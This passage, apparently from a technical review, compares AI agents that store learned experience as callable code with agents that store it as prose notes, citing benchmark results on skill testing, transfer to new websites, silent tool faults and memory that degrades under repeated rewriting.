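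ASI again beat AWM, by about five points with each model. AWM did slightly worse than an agent with no memory, so its original gain may have depended on the model or the setup. CER, which doesn't store programs, did a little better than ASI, although with GPT-4.1 it took 6.4 steps per task, compared with 5.2 for ASI. ASI's lead over AWM therefore doesn't show that programs are the best thing to store, or why ASI does better than AWM.

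### Testing matters more than format

ASI differs from AWM mainly in that it tests its skills and lets the agent call them. ASI's developers tested these differences separately in an ablation, an experiment that changes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They used only WebArena's shopping site.

| Skills | Tested before storage | How the agent uses them | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
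| Text | No | Reads them | 32.6 |
| Programs | Yes | Reads them | 36.4 |
| Programs converted to text | Yes | Reads them | 39.0 |
| Programs (full ASI) | Yes | Calls them | 40.1 |

Full ASI scored 7.5 points higher than untested text. Tested text that the agent could read but not call scored 6.4 points higher than untested text, so making the skills callable added just 1.1.

The agent did worse with skills stored as programs it could only read than with the same skills written as text. It often tried to call the functions it saw in its prompt, and the calls failed because the harness had not made them available as actions.

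The differences are small. WebArena has 187 tasks that use only the shopping site, and the four percentages correspond to 61, 68, 73 and 75 successes. Tested text and full ASI differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap between untested and tested text is twelve tasks, or about six percentage points, but it is also uncertain because its standard error is about five points if the runs are independent.

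Unlike the untested text, the tested text also began as short functions, which a model then converted to prose. Some of the 6.4 points may come from having to write the lesson as a function, which would have removed stray steps like the sorting by price.

A newer experiment changes only the testing and finds a larger effect. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds skills that pair a program with written guidance for each of its steps. An agent can call the program or follow the guidance with its own clicks. Before storing a skill, the system runs it in a test environment and discards it if it fails to run. This test is weaker than ASI's because it does not check whether the skill helped complete a task. The experiment used GPT-5 on a cleaned subset of 154 WebArena tasks in April 2026.

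| Skills | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.7 |
| Tested, agent calls them | 69.5 |
| Tested, agent reads them | 68.8 |
| Untested, agent calls them | 55.2 |

The agent succeeded on nearly the same number of tasks when it called the tested skills as programs as when it read them as text, with a difference of one task. When the skills were untested, its success rate fell by 14.3 points, to below its rate with no skills. The agent also did not learn to avoid the bad skills, since it used at least one skill in 74.0% of tasks when they were untested and in 70.8% when they were tested.

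These results help explain why skills that agents wrote for themselves raised scores in EvoSkill and WikiSkill, which tested the skills first, but lowered scores in SkillsBench, which did not.

Even with these results, the program form matters because it makes skills easy to test. A harness can test a paragraph only by giving it to an agent, whose skill and luck affect the result. ASI's text skills were reliable partly because the harness had tested them as code. A developer could check lessons as programs and still pass them on as prose.

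Written guidance also mattered for the programs in *WebXSkill*. When the researchers removed it and left only the callable programs, GPT-5's success rate fell from 69.5% to 60.4%, almost to the level without skills. The guidance describes what a program will do, which helps the agent decide whether to call the program and what to do if it stops halfway.

The better form also depends on the model. Qwen-3.5-122B solved 53.9% of tasks when it read the skills and 48.7% when it called them. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-122B recovered less reliably than GPT-5 when a program failed. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B also did better by reading, but Qwen3.6-35B did slightly better by calling, so model size alone does not determine which form works better.

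### A fallible judge

AWM and ASI both depend on a language model to decide which attempts succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges work by comparing the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. On WebArena, the best judge had a precision of about 70%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. The judge design that AWM uses did slightly worse, even when run on the newer GPT-4o.

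ASI runs its judge twice, once on the original attempt and once on the rerun. This should catch some errors, but a judge that misinterprets a task the first time will probably do so again. The other two checks only confirm that the agent called a function and that something on the page changed, so a function that reliably does the wrong thing could pass all three.

These errors affect what enters the library but not the benchmark scores, which come from WebArena's own rules. However, Lù and colleagues found that rule-based scoring across five benchmarks passed only 56% of the attempts that experts considered successful, so the success rates for all of these agents may be too low.

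The difference in base models is another reason for caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about a third of WebArena without memory, whereas GPT-5 solved 59.7% of the cleaned subset. These figures are not directly comparable because the task sets differ, but a stronger model has less to gain from a stored search routine. It may also notice a faulty skill sooner, though not reliably, since GPT-5 still did worse with untested skills.

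### From simulated sites to real ones

ASI's developers also tested whether skills learned on the simulated sites would work on real ones. They moved the agents from WebArena's shop to Target, from its forum to Reddit and from its map to Google Maps, with ten tasks for each. The tasks only involved looking up information, and an agent could get partial credit.

| Website | No memory (%) | AWM (%) | ASI (%) |
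|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Reddit | 40.0 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| Google Maps | 63.3 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

ASI clearly beat the agent without memory. Its advantage over AWM in success rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17), but it needed significantly fewer steps. ASI's programs therefore transferred about as well as AWM's text, which conflicts with the result of the *Metis* experiments.

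Some functions still worked after the move and others broke. `search_product` worked on Target at the first attempt. A function for sorting the listings did not, because the simulated shop uses a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. The agent often noticed that a function no longer fitted the site and rarely tried to use it. This failure is milder than the silent one caused by the renamed `next_cursor` field.

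The broken functions had to be repaired or replaced to be useful on the new site. When ASI could write new skills and update old ones there, its success rates stayed the same and it used up to 0.4 fewer steps per task. With updates, AWM's score on Reddit rose from 56.7% to 63.3%, but AWM took more steps on all three sites. Both systems had little time to learn, with only ten tasks per site.

An agent can have a high success rate on a new site without using its old skills. *PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured reuse directly with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that ASI's skills had a reuse rate below 9% on unfamiliar websites. The functions were too closely tied to the pages they came from. ASI's checks could not have prevented this, because they only run a function where it was learned.

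PolySkill deals with the problem by storing a skill's purpose separately from its code. The agent defines what any shopping site should allow, such as searching and adding an item to the cart, then writes a version of each function for a particular shop. On a new shop, it reuses the list of functions but has to work out the clicks and write the site-specific code again, so mainly the plan carries over. This approach raised the reuse rate on unfamiliar sites to 31%.

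Wang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 written guidance from skills learned on WebArena and tested it on 11 live websites. The agent solved 85.1% of tasks, compared with 71.9% without skills. It solved 82.7% with guidance learned for the live sites themselves and 86.1% with callable programs for those sites. The researchers argue that guidance still works on a new website, while fixed scripts do not. Scripts that name particular buttons do seem likely to fail, but the researchers did not try calling the WebArena programs on the live sites.

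*Lifting Traces to Logic* calls such scripts "state-blind" because they run the same commands whatever the page contains. It proposes programs with explicit conditions. For example, a function could check for a list of airports before continuing. Such a program could handle variations that its writer foresaw, but a model would still have to interpret a new page layout.

Moving a program to another model is easier than moving it to another website, because the pages stay the same. ASI's developers did not test this, but *SKILL-DISCO* (June 2026) did. GPT-4o produced a library of skills, which the researchers gave unchanged to five other models, including Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5-mini. On WebArena, no model did worse with the library, and Qwen3.5-4B's success rate rose by a relative 85%. In the household game ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B reached 98.5% with the skills, compared with 96.3% for the model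 that had produced them.

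## Metis: the same experience stored as text and as code

Programs did at least as well as text in most of the web experiments, but text did better in an experiment in the appendix of *Metis* (June 2026). The agent solved 73.3% of its tasks with lessons stored as text, 63.3% with no memory, and only 53.3% with lessons stored as code.

### The experiment

The researchers used the 90 tasks in the training set of AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps. Agents operate the apps through 457 API functions, the commands that an app offers to other software. Each task is a request in ordinary language, and a test program then checks the apps to see whether the agent fulfilled it.

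GPT-4o attempted the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied the record of each attempt and wrote memories, either as notes that GPT-4o read in full or as functions that it could call but not read. Using two models let the researchers separate the cost of writing memories from the cost of using them. But the memories could also contain Sonnet's own knowledge, so any gain may come partly from having a stronger model write them.

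The researchers tested the memories in two ways. In the streaming condition, GPT-4o worked through the tasks in a fixed order and could use only memories from earlier tasks, as a deployed agent would. In the "oracle" condition, GPT-4o first attempted all 90 tasks, and Sonnet wrote memories from each record separately. GPT-4o then attempted the tasks again with the whole collection available. Before this second round, the researchers removed one tool they had identified as broken, but they did not edit the notes.

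| | No memory | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rounds to write the memories | none | 224 | 562 |
| Tokens to write the memories | none | 3.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Agent steps on commonly solved tasks | 375 | 272 | 204 |
| Agent tokens on commonly solved tasks | 2.4 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Tasks solved, oracle (%) | 63.3 | 78.9 | 75.6 |
| Tasks solved, streaming (%) | 63.3 | 73.3 | 53.3 |

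Sonnet needed 2.5 times as many rounds for code as for text because it had to look up documentation, run each function in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and fix the errors. The rounds were shorter, so it used only 1.3 times as many tokens.

Code cut the number of steps the agent took by 46%, compared with 27% for text, because one call replaces a procedure that an agent working from a note must still carry out itself. However, these figures cover only the tasks that GPT-4o solved under all three conditions, so they exclude any task it failed because of a tool.

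In the streaming condition, GPT-4o solved 66 of 90 tasks with text, 57 with no memory and 48 with code. The 18-task gap between text and code is unlikely to be chance, but run-to-run variation could produce the nine-task gap between code and no memory.

*Metis* attributes the fall from 75.6% to 53.3% to code's failure to transfer to new tasks, but the two conditions also differ in other ways. Early in the stream, GPT-4o had few memories to use. Mistakes could also compound, because a bad tool could spoil an attempt and Sonnet would then write the next tool from the spoiled record. Text faced the same difficulties and lost only 5.6 points, so they probably don't explain most of code's fall by themselves. The removal of the broken tool is harder to rule out as a cause, because it helped only code. *Metis* gives no oracle score with that tool left in, so we can't tell how much of the 22-point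 fall came from poor transfer and how much from a few bad tools that GPT-4o kept calling.

### Why a bad tool does more harm than a bad note

Suppose the agent in the file-service example had written `delete_matching` before the user corrected it, when it still thought that the first fifty files were all of them. The function would have no loop. Every agent that called it would get fifty files from a function described as handling all of them, and would repeat the original mistake without knowing that anyone had made a decision about paging. Agents would inherit the error exactly, for the same reason that they would inherit a correct procedure exactly.

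A note written from the same session would be wrong too. It might tell the agent to search once and delete the results. But an agent following the note would run the search itself and see the reply, including the marker for the next page, so it could depart from the note. In both forms, Sonnet tended to write memories that fitted one task too closely, and it sometimes generalized from a failed attempt, but GPT-4o had a chance to correct the error only when it was using notes.

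The researchers don't say how often a tool discouraged GPT-4o from rechecking the apps, but a later experiment makes the effect plausible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke tools while agents were using them. The agents ran on six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a list with an item missing.

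The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts.

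Kraishan's faults each occurred only once, so an agent could get a correct answer by repeating the call, whereas a stored function with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compared these two situations in data-analysis agents. The agents often recovered from a single wrong result simply by trying again, but when the tool kept returning wrong results, they went on accepting them even after checking. To catch a bug in a stored tool, an agent therefore needs some other source of evidence, such as the app itself.

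Exact inheritance is valuable when the original behavior was good. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested three frozen programs for robot tasks, such as stacking bowls, on 50 new layouts each. The programs succeeded in 148 of 150 trials when they ran without a model. They succeeded in 147 when a DeepSeek model decided how to call them. That model had not written the programs and had read only their documentation. Each program's success rate also matched its score on an earlier qualifying test. In this case, a single test predicted how well each program would work for later users, which no one can guarantee for a paragraph of advice.

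### When a plan becomes a program

The *Metis* researchers concluded that an agent should start with text and turn it into code only where there is enough repeated use to justify the cost. They built a system, also called Metis, that sorts its notes into three kinds. Facts describe the environment, pitfalls describe mistakes and their consequences, and plans describe procedures. In the file-service example, "results come in pages of fifty" is a fact, and "search, fetch every page, then delete" is a plan. Only plans can become code, as follows:

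1. Before each task, a model selects the notes and tools that seem relevant.
2. If it selects plan *p*, the harness adds the task to a list *B(p)*. It does this whether or not the agent goes on to succeed.
3. When the list reaches a set length, so that |*B(p)*| ≥ *θ*, a model tries to turn the plan into one or more functions. It sees the plan, the wording of the tasks and the descriptions of existing tools, and it can try out code in the sandbox. It does not see the records of earlier attempts.
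4. Each function must be useful for at least two tasks with different structures. Details that vary, such as names and dates, must be inputs.
5. The harness checks that the function compiles and that every other function it calls is available. The model gets one chance to fix an error, and a second failure means rejection.
6. If the function passes, the harness links it to the plan. The plan remains as text, and Sonnet may later revise it to mention the new tool. The list *B(p)* starts again from empty.

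Leaving out the old records is a sensible response to the appendix experiment. A record contains failed calls, temporary variables and details of one user's request, and Sonnet had been copying some of these into its tools. The wording of several tasks shows what a function must handle without including an agent's past mistakes.

The rule counts how often the harness selects a plan, not how often the plan works, so an often-selected plan that fails every time would still qualify. The researchers argue that even a failed task shows what kind of request the function should cover. That is true, but a mistake in the plan could pass into the code. For example, a version of `delete_matching` that fetches only the first page would still compile. The formal check would not catch the mistake, though the model might notice it when it tries the function in the sandbox.

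Other systems require evidence of success. SKILL.nb turns a step into code only after past runs have supported it. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system that makes a procedure callable only after checking the evidence for it, how much it helps and how consistent it has been recently. It then keeps a running estimate of each skill's success rate, which falls when a user corrects or rejects the result. If a skill fails, the agent goes back to the records of earlier tasks.

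### What the rule added

To test the parts of Metis separately, the researchers built memories from the 90 training tasks, froze them, and had GPT-4o attempt a different set of AppWorld tasks. "Eager" below is a version that writes code after every task instead of waiting for a plan to recur.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens to build memory (millions) | Agent rounds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
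| No memory | 56.1 | 0 | 11.46 |
| Text only | 62.3 | 4.96 | 9.25 |
| Code only | 60.2 | 4.89 | 8.89 |
| Eager | 63.2 | 11.6 | 7.68 |
| Full system | 66.7 | 7.9 | 8.46 |

Code alone now beat the baseline by 4.1 points, after falling 10 points below it in the streaming experiment. The code still came from single tasks, since a version without plans has nothing to count. The researchers attribute the improvement to checking new tools and no longer showing the code writer old records. Freezing the memory before the test may also have helped, because a bad tool could no longer spoil the attempts Sonnet used to write the next tool. The result rules out the simplest reading of the appendix, that lessons stored as code always do harm on new tasks.

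Text alone scored 2.1 points higher than code alone, which is probably a task or two on this small test set. The full system led both by more, but still by only a handful of tasks.

The eager version used 47% more tokens to build its memory than the full system, which waits for recurrence. The full system was also 3.5 points more accurate, but this gain is less certain than the token saving. There is some further evidence that the eager version's extra tools were worse. On the same tasks, GPT-4o called 41% of the eager version's tools at least once, compared with 56% of the full system's. However, the eager version needed the fewest rounds per task, so its larger library did save some work.

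### Notes from other kinds of task

Metis keeps most of its experience as text because text seemed to transfer better. But text can be anything from a list of exact commands to a general maxim, and these may not transfer equally well. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, April 2026) compared four kinds of text on six coding benchmarks, which ranged from short programming puzzles to repairs in large software projects and machine-learning research.

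GPT-5-mini first attempted the tasks and then wrote memories from its records. When the researchers tested it on one benchmark, they gave it memories only from the other five. For each task, the harness added three memories, chosen by a search, to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts, followed by its average for a single attempt.

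| Memory | Contents | One of three (%) | Single attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Trajectory | All commands and their results | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| Workflow | The reusable commands, with a goal | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Summary | What happened, and why it worked or failed | 54.6 | 45.1 |
| Insight | A general lesson without file names or other details | 56.0 | 45.4 |

More abstract memories helped more, but the differences were small, especially for a single attempt, where insights were 0.3 points ahead of summaries.

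Insights also differ from trajectories in length and style, so Kim and colleagues ran a second test that compared insights only with each other. They had a model guess the original task from each insight. A close guess meant the insight still contained a lot about that task. On three of the benchmarks, the 30% of insights that contained the least about their original task led to an average score of 53.4%, compared with 52.3% for the 30% that contained the most. This fits the explanation that abstraction itself helps, but a 1.1-point difference is weak support.

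Memory helped mostly by passing on ways of working. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the cases in which memory turned a failure into a success, and algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. One insight from a set of programming puzzles was to write a quick test after a small fix. GPT-5-mini used it when repairing Django, a large web framework, and succeeded on a task it had failed without memory.

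Text also caused failures. One workflow came from an R project in which the agent had created a file by writing it all at once. GPT-5-mini followed this pattern like a fixed script in a C++ project and overwrote existing files without checking how they were organized. In another case, the model misinterpreted a sound insight. The note advised checking that all the necessary files existed before starting an expensive experiment. GPT-5-mini took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training the task required. A program that checked for the files could not have been misread in this way.

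A note doesn't always make an agent more careful. Kim and colleagues found that memories about testing sometimes gave agents false confidence, so that they relied on superficial checks and missed parts of the specification. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that most memory systems give an agent any memory that looks relevant, without testing whether the commands and assumptions in it still apply. The agent then has to recognize a bad note itself before it can ignore it.

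GPT-5-mini gained less from other models' insights than from its own. On single attempts across three benchmarks, it averaged 51.5% with no memory, 54.3% with its own insights, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 51.8% with DeepSeek V3.2's. But Qwen3-Coder did equally well with its own insights and with GPT-5-mini's.

The agent read all four kinds of memory as text, even when the text consisted of commands. The experiment therefore tests how abstract a memory should be, not whether an agent should read a procedure or call it. A trajectory full of old commands can be as narrow as a badly written tool, and it doesn't save the agent any steps.

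### Why the comparisons disagree

In the web experiments, ASI's callable programs scored about four points higher than AWM's text workflows, but in the streaming experiment, code scored twenty points lower than text. The table shows these results alongside the other two comparisons from *Metis*.

| Experiment | Check on the code | What was new | Text (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM and ASI on WebArena | Rerun of the original task | Later tasks on the same site | 36.3 | 40.4 |
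| *Metis*, streaming | Trial runs in a sandbox | Later tasks in AppWorld | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| *Metis*, oracle | The same, with one tool removed by hand | Nothing | 78.9 | 75.6 |
| *Metis*, frozen memory | Sandbox and compile check | A separate set of AppWorld tasks | 62.3 | 60.2 |

Differences in testing probably explain much of the disagreement. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), ASI learned only from attempts judged successful and reran the task before storing a function. Sonnet also learned from failed attempts, and it ran its tools in a sandbox, which can show that a function runs but not that it does the right thing. This explanation fits the web ablations, in which testing mattered much more than whether the agent called a skill or read it.

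In August 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Better, Faster, Stronger*. They first ran ASI without its check because a deployed agent often can't undo its actions and repeat a task. When they restored the check on a set of simulated science tasks, ASI's average performance rose, especially early on, because the check filtered out broken skills.

Their own system, SpeedRunner, gets reliable code another way. It never repeats a task. After every ten tasks, a coding agent searches the records of all earlier attempts for functions that keep failing, and edits or deletes them. With GPT-5.4-mini, SpeedRunner raised the success rate in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows instructions, from about 67% to nearly 100%. It produced about an eighth as much output as an agent without memory. So code can work in a stream of new tasks without rerunning any of them, if the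 agent that writes it can compare many attempts and correct old functions. By contrast, Sonnet wrote each tool in the *Metis* appendix from a single record.

How often tasks recur also matters. ASI worked through one website at a time, and many tasks on a site begin with the same search box, so a short search function fits most of them. AppWorld tasks, by contrast, combine commands from several apps in different ways. Code works best when the procedure hardly changes. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) replaced written procedures for handling alarms with fixed tools and tested them on 1,500 past alarms. Errors fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. The fixed tools prevented one mistake the models had sometimes made when following the written procedures, which was using a similar but incorrect measurement.

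*Metis* contains a cleaner test of the effect of recurring tasks, using the same benchmark and agent throughout. The researchers compared their full system with SkillX, which stores skills for the agent to read, some of them containing code. On AppWorld's official test set, whose scenarios do not appear in training, Metis solved 60.1% of tasks and SkillX 54.8%, compared with 51.8% without memory. The researchers then pooled the training and test tasks and split them again at random, so that variants of one scenario could appear on both sides. On this split, Metis solved 66.1% and SkillX 65.5%, compared with 54.8% without memory. The two ways of storing experience were almost equally good when tasks recurred, but SkillX lost most of its benefit when tasks did not recur.

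The experiments also differ in how new their test tasks were. ASI was usually tested on new requests on a familiar site, with the same buttons in the same places. The *Metis* tests used new requests to familiar apps, since the researchers left out the AppWorld tests that use apps absent from training. Kim and colleagues took their memories from entirely different benchmarks than the ones they tested on. In *Beyond Domains* (2026), agents with GPT-4.1 reused stored web skills much less on a new website than on a new task, and even less in a new subject area. This held for both ASI and PolySkill, which was designed to carry skills between sites.

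The best kind of text may also depend on this distance. *EvoMemBench* (2026), which tested many memory systems with DeepSeek V3.2, found that retrieving similar past cases worked best for tasks that involve calling tools, where similar calls and inputs recur. A past case is useful when the next task closely resembles it. Kim and colleagues found that abstract insights help most, but they had excluded the closest matches by taking every memory from another benchmark.

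Whether code or prose works better can also depend on the model. Huang and colleagues compared SpeedRunner with a system that keeps its lessons as prose in the prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini, SpeedRunner did better on two benchmarks and tied on the third. With Gemini 3 Flash, prose had the higher success rate on all three, although SpeedRunner used far less output. Prose also did better on the science tasks with Qwen-3.5-27B. In each case where prose did better, the model had started from a higher score than GPT-5.4-mini. Huang and colleagues suspect that SpeedRunner left too many decisions to code. In a survival game where zombies can attack at any moment, it cut calls to Gemini by 94%, leaving the model few chances to react. But GPT-4o, which is weaker than any of these models, also did better with text, so a strong model's judgment can't explain the *Metis* result.

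## Prose lessons that are rewritten again and again

Reflexion, one of the agents that Voyager's developers used for comparison in 2023, learns by writing notes about its failures. It only adds notes. In many later systems, a model also merges and rewrites existing notes as new experience comes in, and this rewriting causes much of the damage to lessons kept as prose.

### From adding lessons to merging them

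Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let an agent attempt the same task several times:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a test, a simple rule or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
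4. The harness adds this reflection to the agent's memory, resets the task and lets the agent try again.

In the household game ALFWorld, the evaluator was a rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Running on GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Without reflections, it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. It typically failed because it acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and reflections removed almost all of these cases.

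Shinn and colleagues also tested whether reflections help an agent that can already see its last attempt. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, adding reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Each reflection is based directly on a fresh record and used in another attempt at the same task. The harness keeps only the latest one to three, because more might not have fitted in the context windows of the time. A bad reflection can therefore mislead the agent for a few attempts at most.

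An agent that saves lessons for future tasks can't discard them so quickly, and if it only adds new ones, its notes eventually become too long for the prompt. Usually, a model merges the lessons, which can drop details such as the file-service example's instruction to ask before deleting. The next merge starts from the shortened note, so it can't recover those details unless someone has kept the original.

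### A memory that collapsed in one step

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system where a model rewrites its whole memory after each task, was run on the AppWorld benchmark. After 60 steps, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model replaced the memory with one of 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory at all.

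Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They give only one example, so it isn't clear how often it happens. They also describe a milder problem, brevity bias, in which repeated optimization makes prompts short and generic. In one earlier study of prompts for writing software tests, optimization kept producing instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

The ACE system stores its memory as a list of separate bullets, each with an ID and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one model call draws lessons from the record and another turns them into a few new bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. No model rewrites the whole list, so most bullets stay exactly the same from one version to the next.

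With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE beat other ways of adapting the prompt by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. It also cut the time needed to update the memory by 86.9%, because writing a few bullets is much faster than rewriting all of it.

Small edits should prevent a sudden collapse, but they don't prevent a gradual decline. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, from May 2026, tests ACE on AppWorld over 400 steps. With GPT-5.4-mini, ACE finished 50 points below its peak, the largest fall of the seven memory systems compared. With Claude Sonnet 5, the fall was 10 points.

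### Forgetting how to solve a puzzle

Most experiments in *Useful Memories* use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark made of small colored grids. The model is given ten pairs of input and output grids and has to write a Python function that turns each input into its output. Each puzzle combines a rule for picking out objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with an operation such as recoloring or shifting them. The puzzles fall into six families, one for each selection rule.

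They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave it the correct solutions. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from them and then attempted the same puzzles again. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update, it solved 18. When it updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, or 52.6%. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body and its figure show that it solved about that share.)

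The fall from 100% overstates the damage because the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may well fail it the next time. In ten repeats of the experiment, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with lessons from a single update and 55.8% with streamed lessons. This gap is smaller than in the first run but still too large to be due to chance.

The researchers then used a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. They again ran everything ten times.

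| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Streamed lessons, one pass through the puzzles | 55.1 | 22 |
| Streamed lessons, ten passes | 38.5 | 20 |

After one pass the average had barely changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles. Bad luck can't explain this, because a puzzle that the model solves half the time would go unsolved in ten runs only about once in a thousand. On the other 22 puzzles its accuracy works out to about 83%, well above the average without memory. The lessons seem to have made GPT-5.4 more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others, which the average alone doesn't show.

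### Rising and then falling

Memory usually helps at first. The researchers gave four newer models full control of their own memory files in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
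| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models' scores peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished better than it had started. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline, since some of any peak is luck, and GPT-5.5's peak was just one puzzle above its starting score. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished five puzzles below their scores without memory, which the choice of peak can't explain.

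The same rise and fall appeared elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and had dropped by the hundredth. On WebShop, a simulated store, an agent using AWM's text workflows succeeded 64% of the time with workflows from 8 examples but 20% of the time with workflows from 128, the same rate as with no memory. But LangMem, another of the seven systems, lost nothing on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5.

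Long prompts don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

Starting with good lessons didn't help either. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a memory for ALFWorld, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then kept updating it from the same set of past attempts. Three Qwen3.5 models that used the memory did worse as the updates went on. In any group of agents that share a memory store, one weak model with permission to edit can spoil lessons that a stronger model wrote.

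### Which part of the update does the damage

A streamed update could lose information in three ways. The model may leave something out when it first turns an example into a lesson. Errors in the old lessons may influence the new ones, because the model reads the old lessons as it writes. And each time the model edits an existing lesson, it may remove some of the detail.

To separate these effects, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do during an update. The model had to update its memory after every puzzle, and they tested it after 400 puzzles.

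| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons (the default) | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the examples themselves and write no lessons | 76.6 |

With no memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%, so 400 rounds of ordinary updates had left it with a gain of less than five points.

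The best test of rewriting compares the default with the version that could add and delete lessons, because the two differ only in whether the model could edit a lesson. Accuracy was 20.8 points higher without editing. Deleting lessons helped, since accuracy was 14 points lower when the model could only add them. Hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add raised accuracy by 20 points. The researchers call rewriting the most damaging part of the process, but by these figures, reading flawed old lessons lowered accuracy about as much. The results for the three restricted versions have no error bars, and with only 50 test puzzles, differences of a few points mean little.

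Hiding the old lessons is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. With updates after every eight puzzles, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries, until they no longer fitted in the context window. Hiding the lessons had also lost its benefit after 200 puzzles, when accuracy was 56% with them hidden and 58% with them visible. Larger batches mean fewer updates, so errors have fewer chances to build on each other, and the model can also see where new material belongs.

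Larger batches helped the default version too. After 400 puzzles, its accuracy was 43.2% when it updated after every puzzle, 47.8% when it updated after every eight and 59.0% after every 32. Even the highest of these was well below the 76.6% from keeping the examples.

It is less clear whether a model can be trusted to decide when to consolidate. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4 mostly chose to keep raw examples, and it did better than when it had to consolidate at every step. In the ten-run repeats, free choice scored higher than forced consolidation with updates after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower with updates after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

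### Keeping the examples

The 76.6% came from examples stored as code, which were puzzles with their correct Python solutions. With examples stored in natural language, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4%. Both scores are averages of ten runs, and neither kind of memory got worse as it grew. Another figure in the paper shows a much larger gap, 86% for code and 66% for natural language, when the prompt contained examples from the same family of puzzles. The ten-run comparison is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

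GPT-5.4 read the code in its prompt but didn't call it, so this result is not evidence for stored programs in the sense used here. Code also has an advantage on these puzzles, because the answer is a Python function and the model can adapt an old one.

The researchers attribute the ablation's gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to details lost when GPT-5.4 first wrote each lesson. But the lessons were prose, and prose examples scored 70.4%, so nearly all of the gap may come from using prose instead of code, and almost none from writing each lesson once without seeing or changing the others.

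Results from ALFWorld also suggest that writing something down once does little harm. A model summarized each past attempt separately, and the summaries were never merged. With all the summaries in its prompt, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91.1% of tasks, compared with 51.6% with no memory. Using the same attempts, it completed 75.3% with ACE, 69.1% with AWM and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Results on AppWorld were mixed. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE (74%) than with any selection of past attempts (at most 70%).

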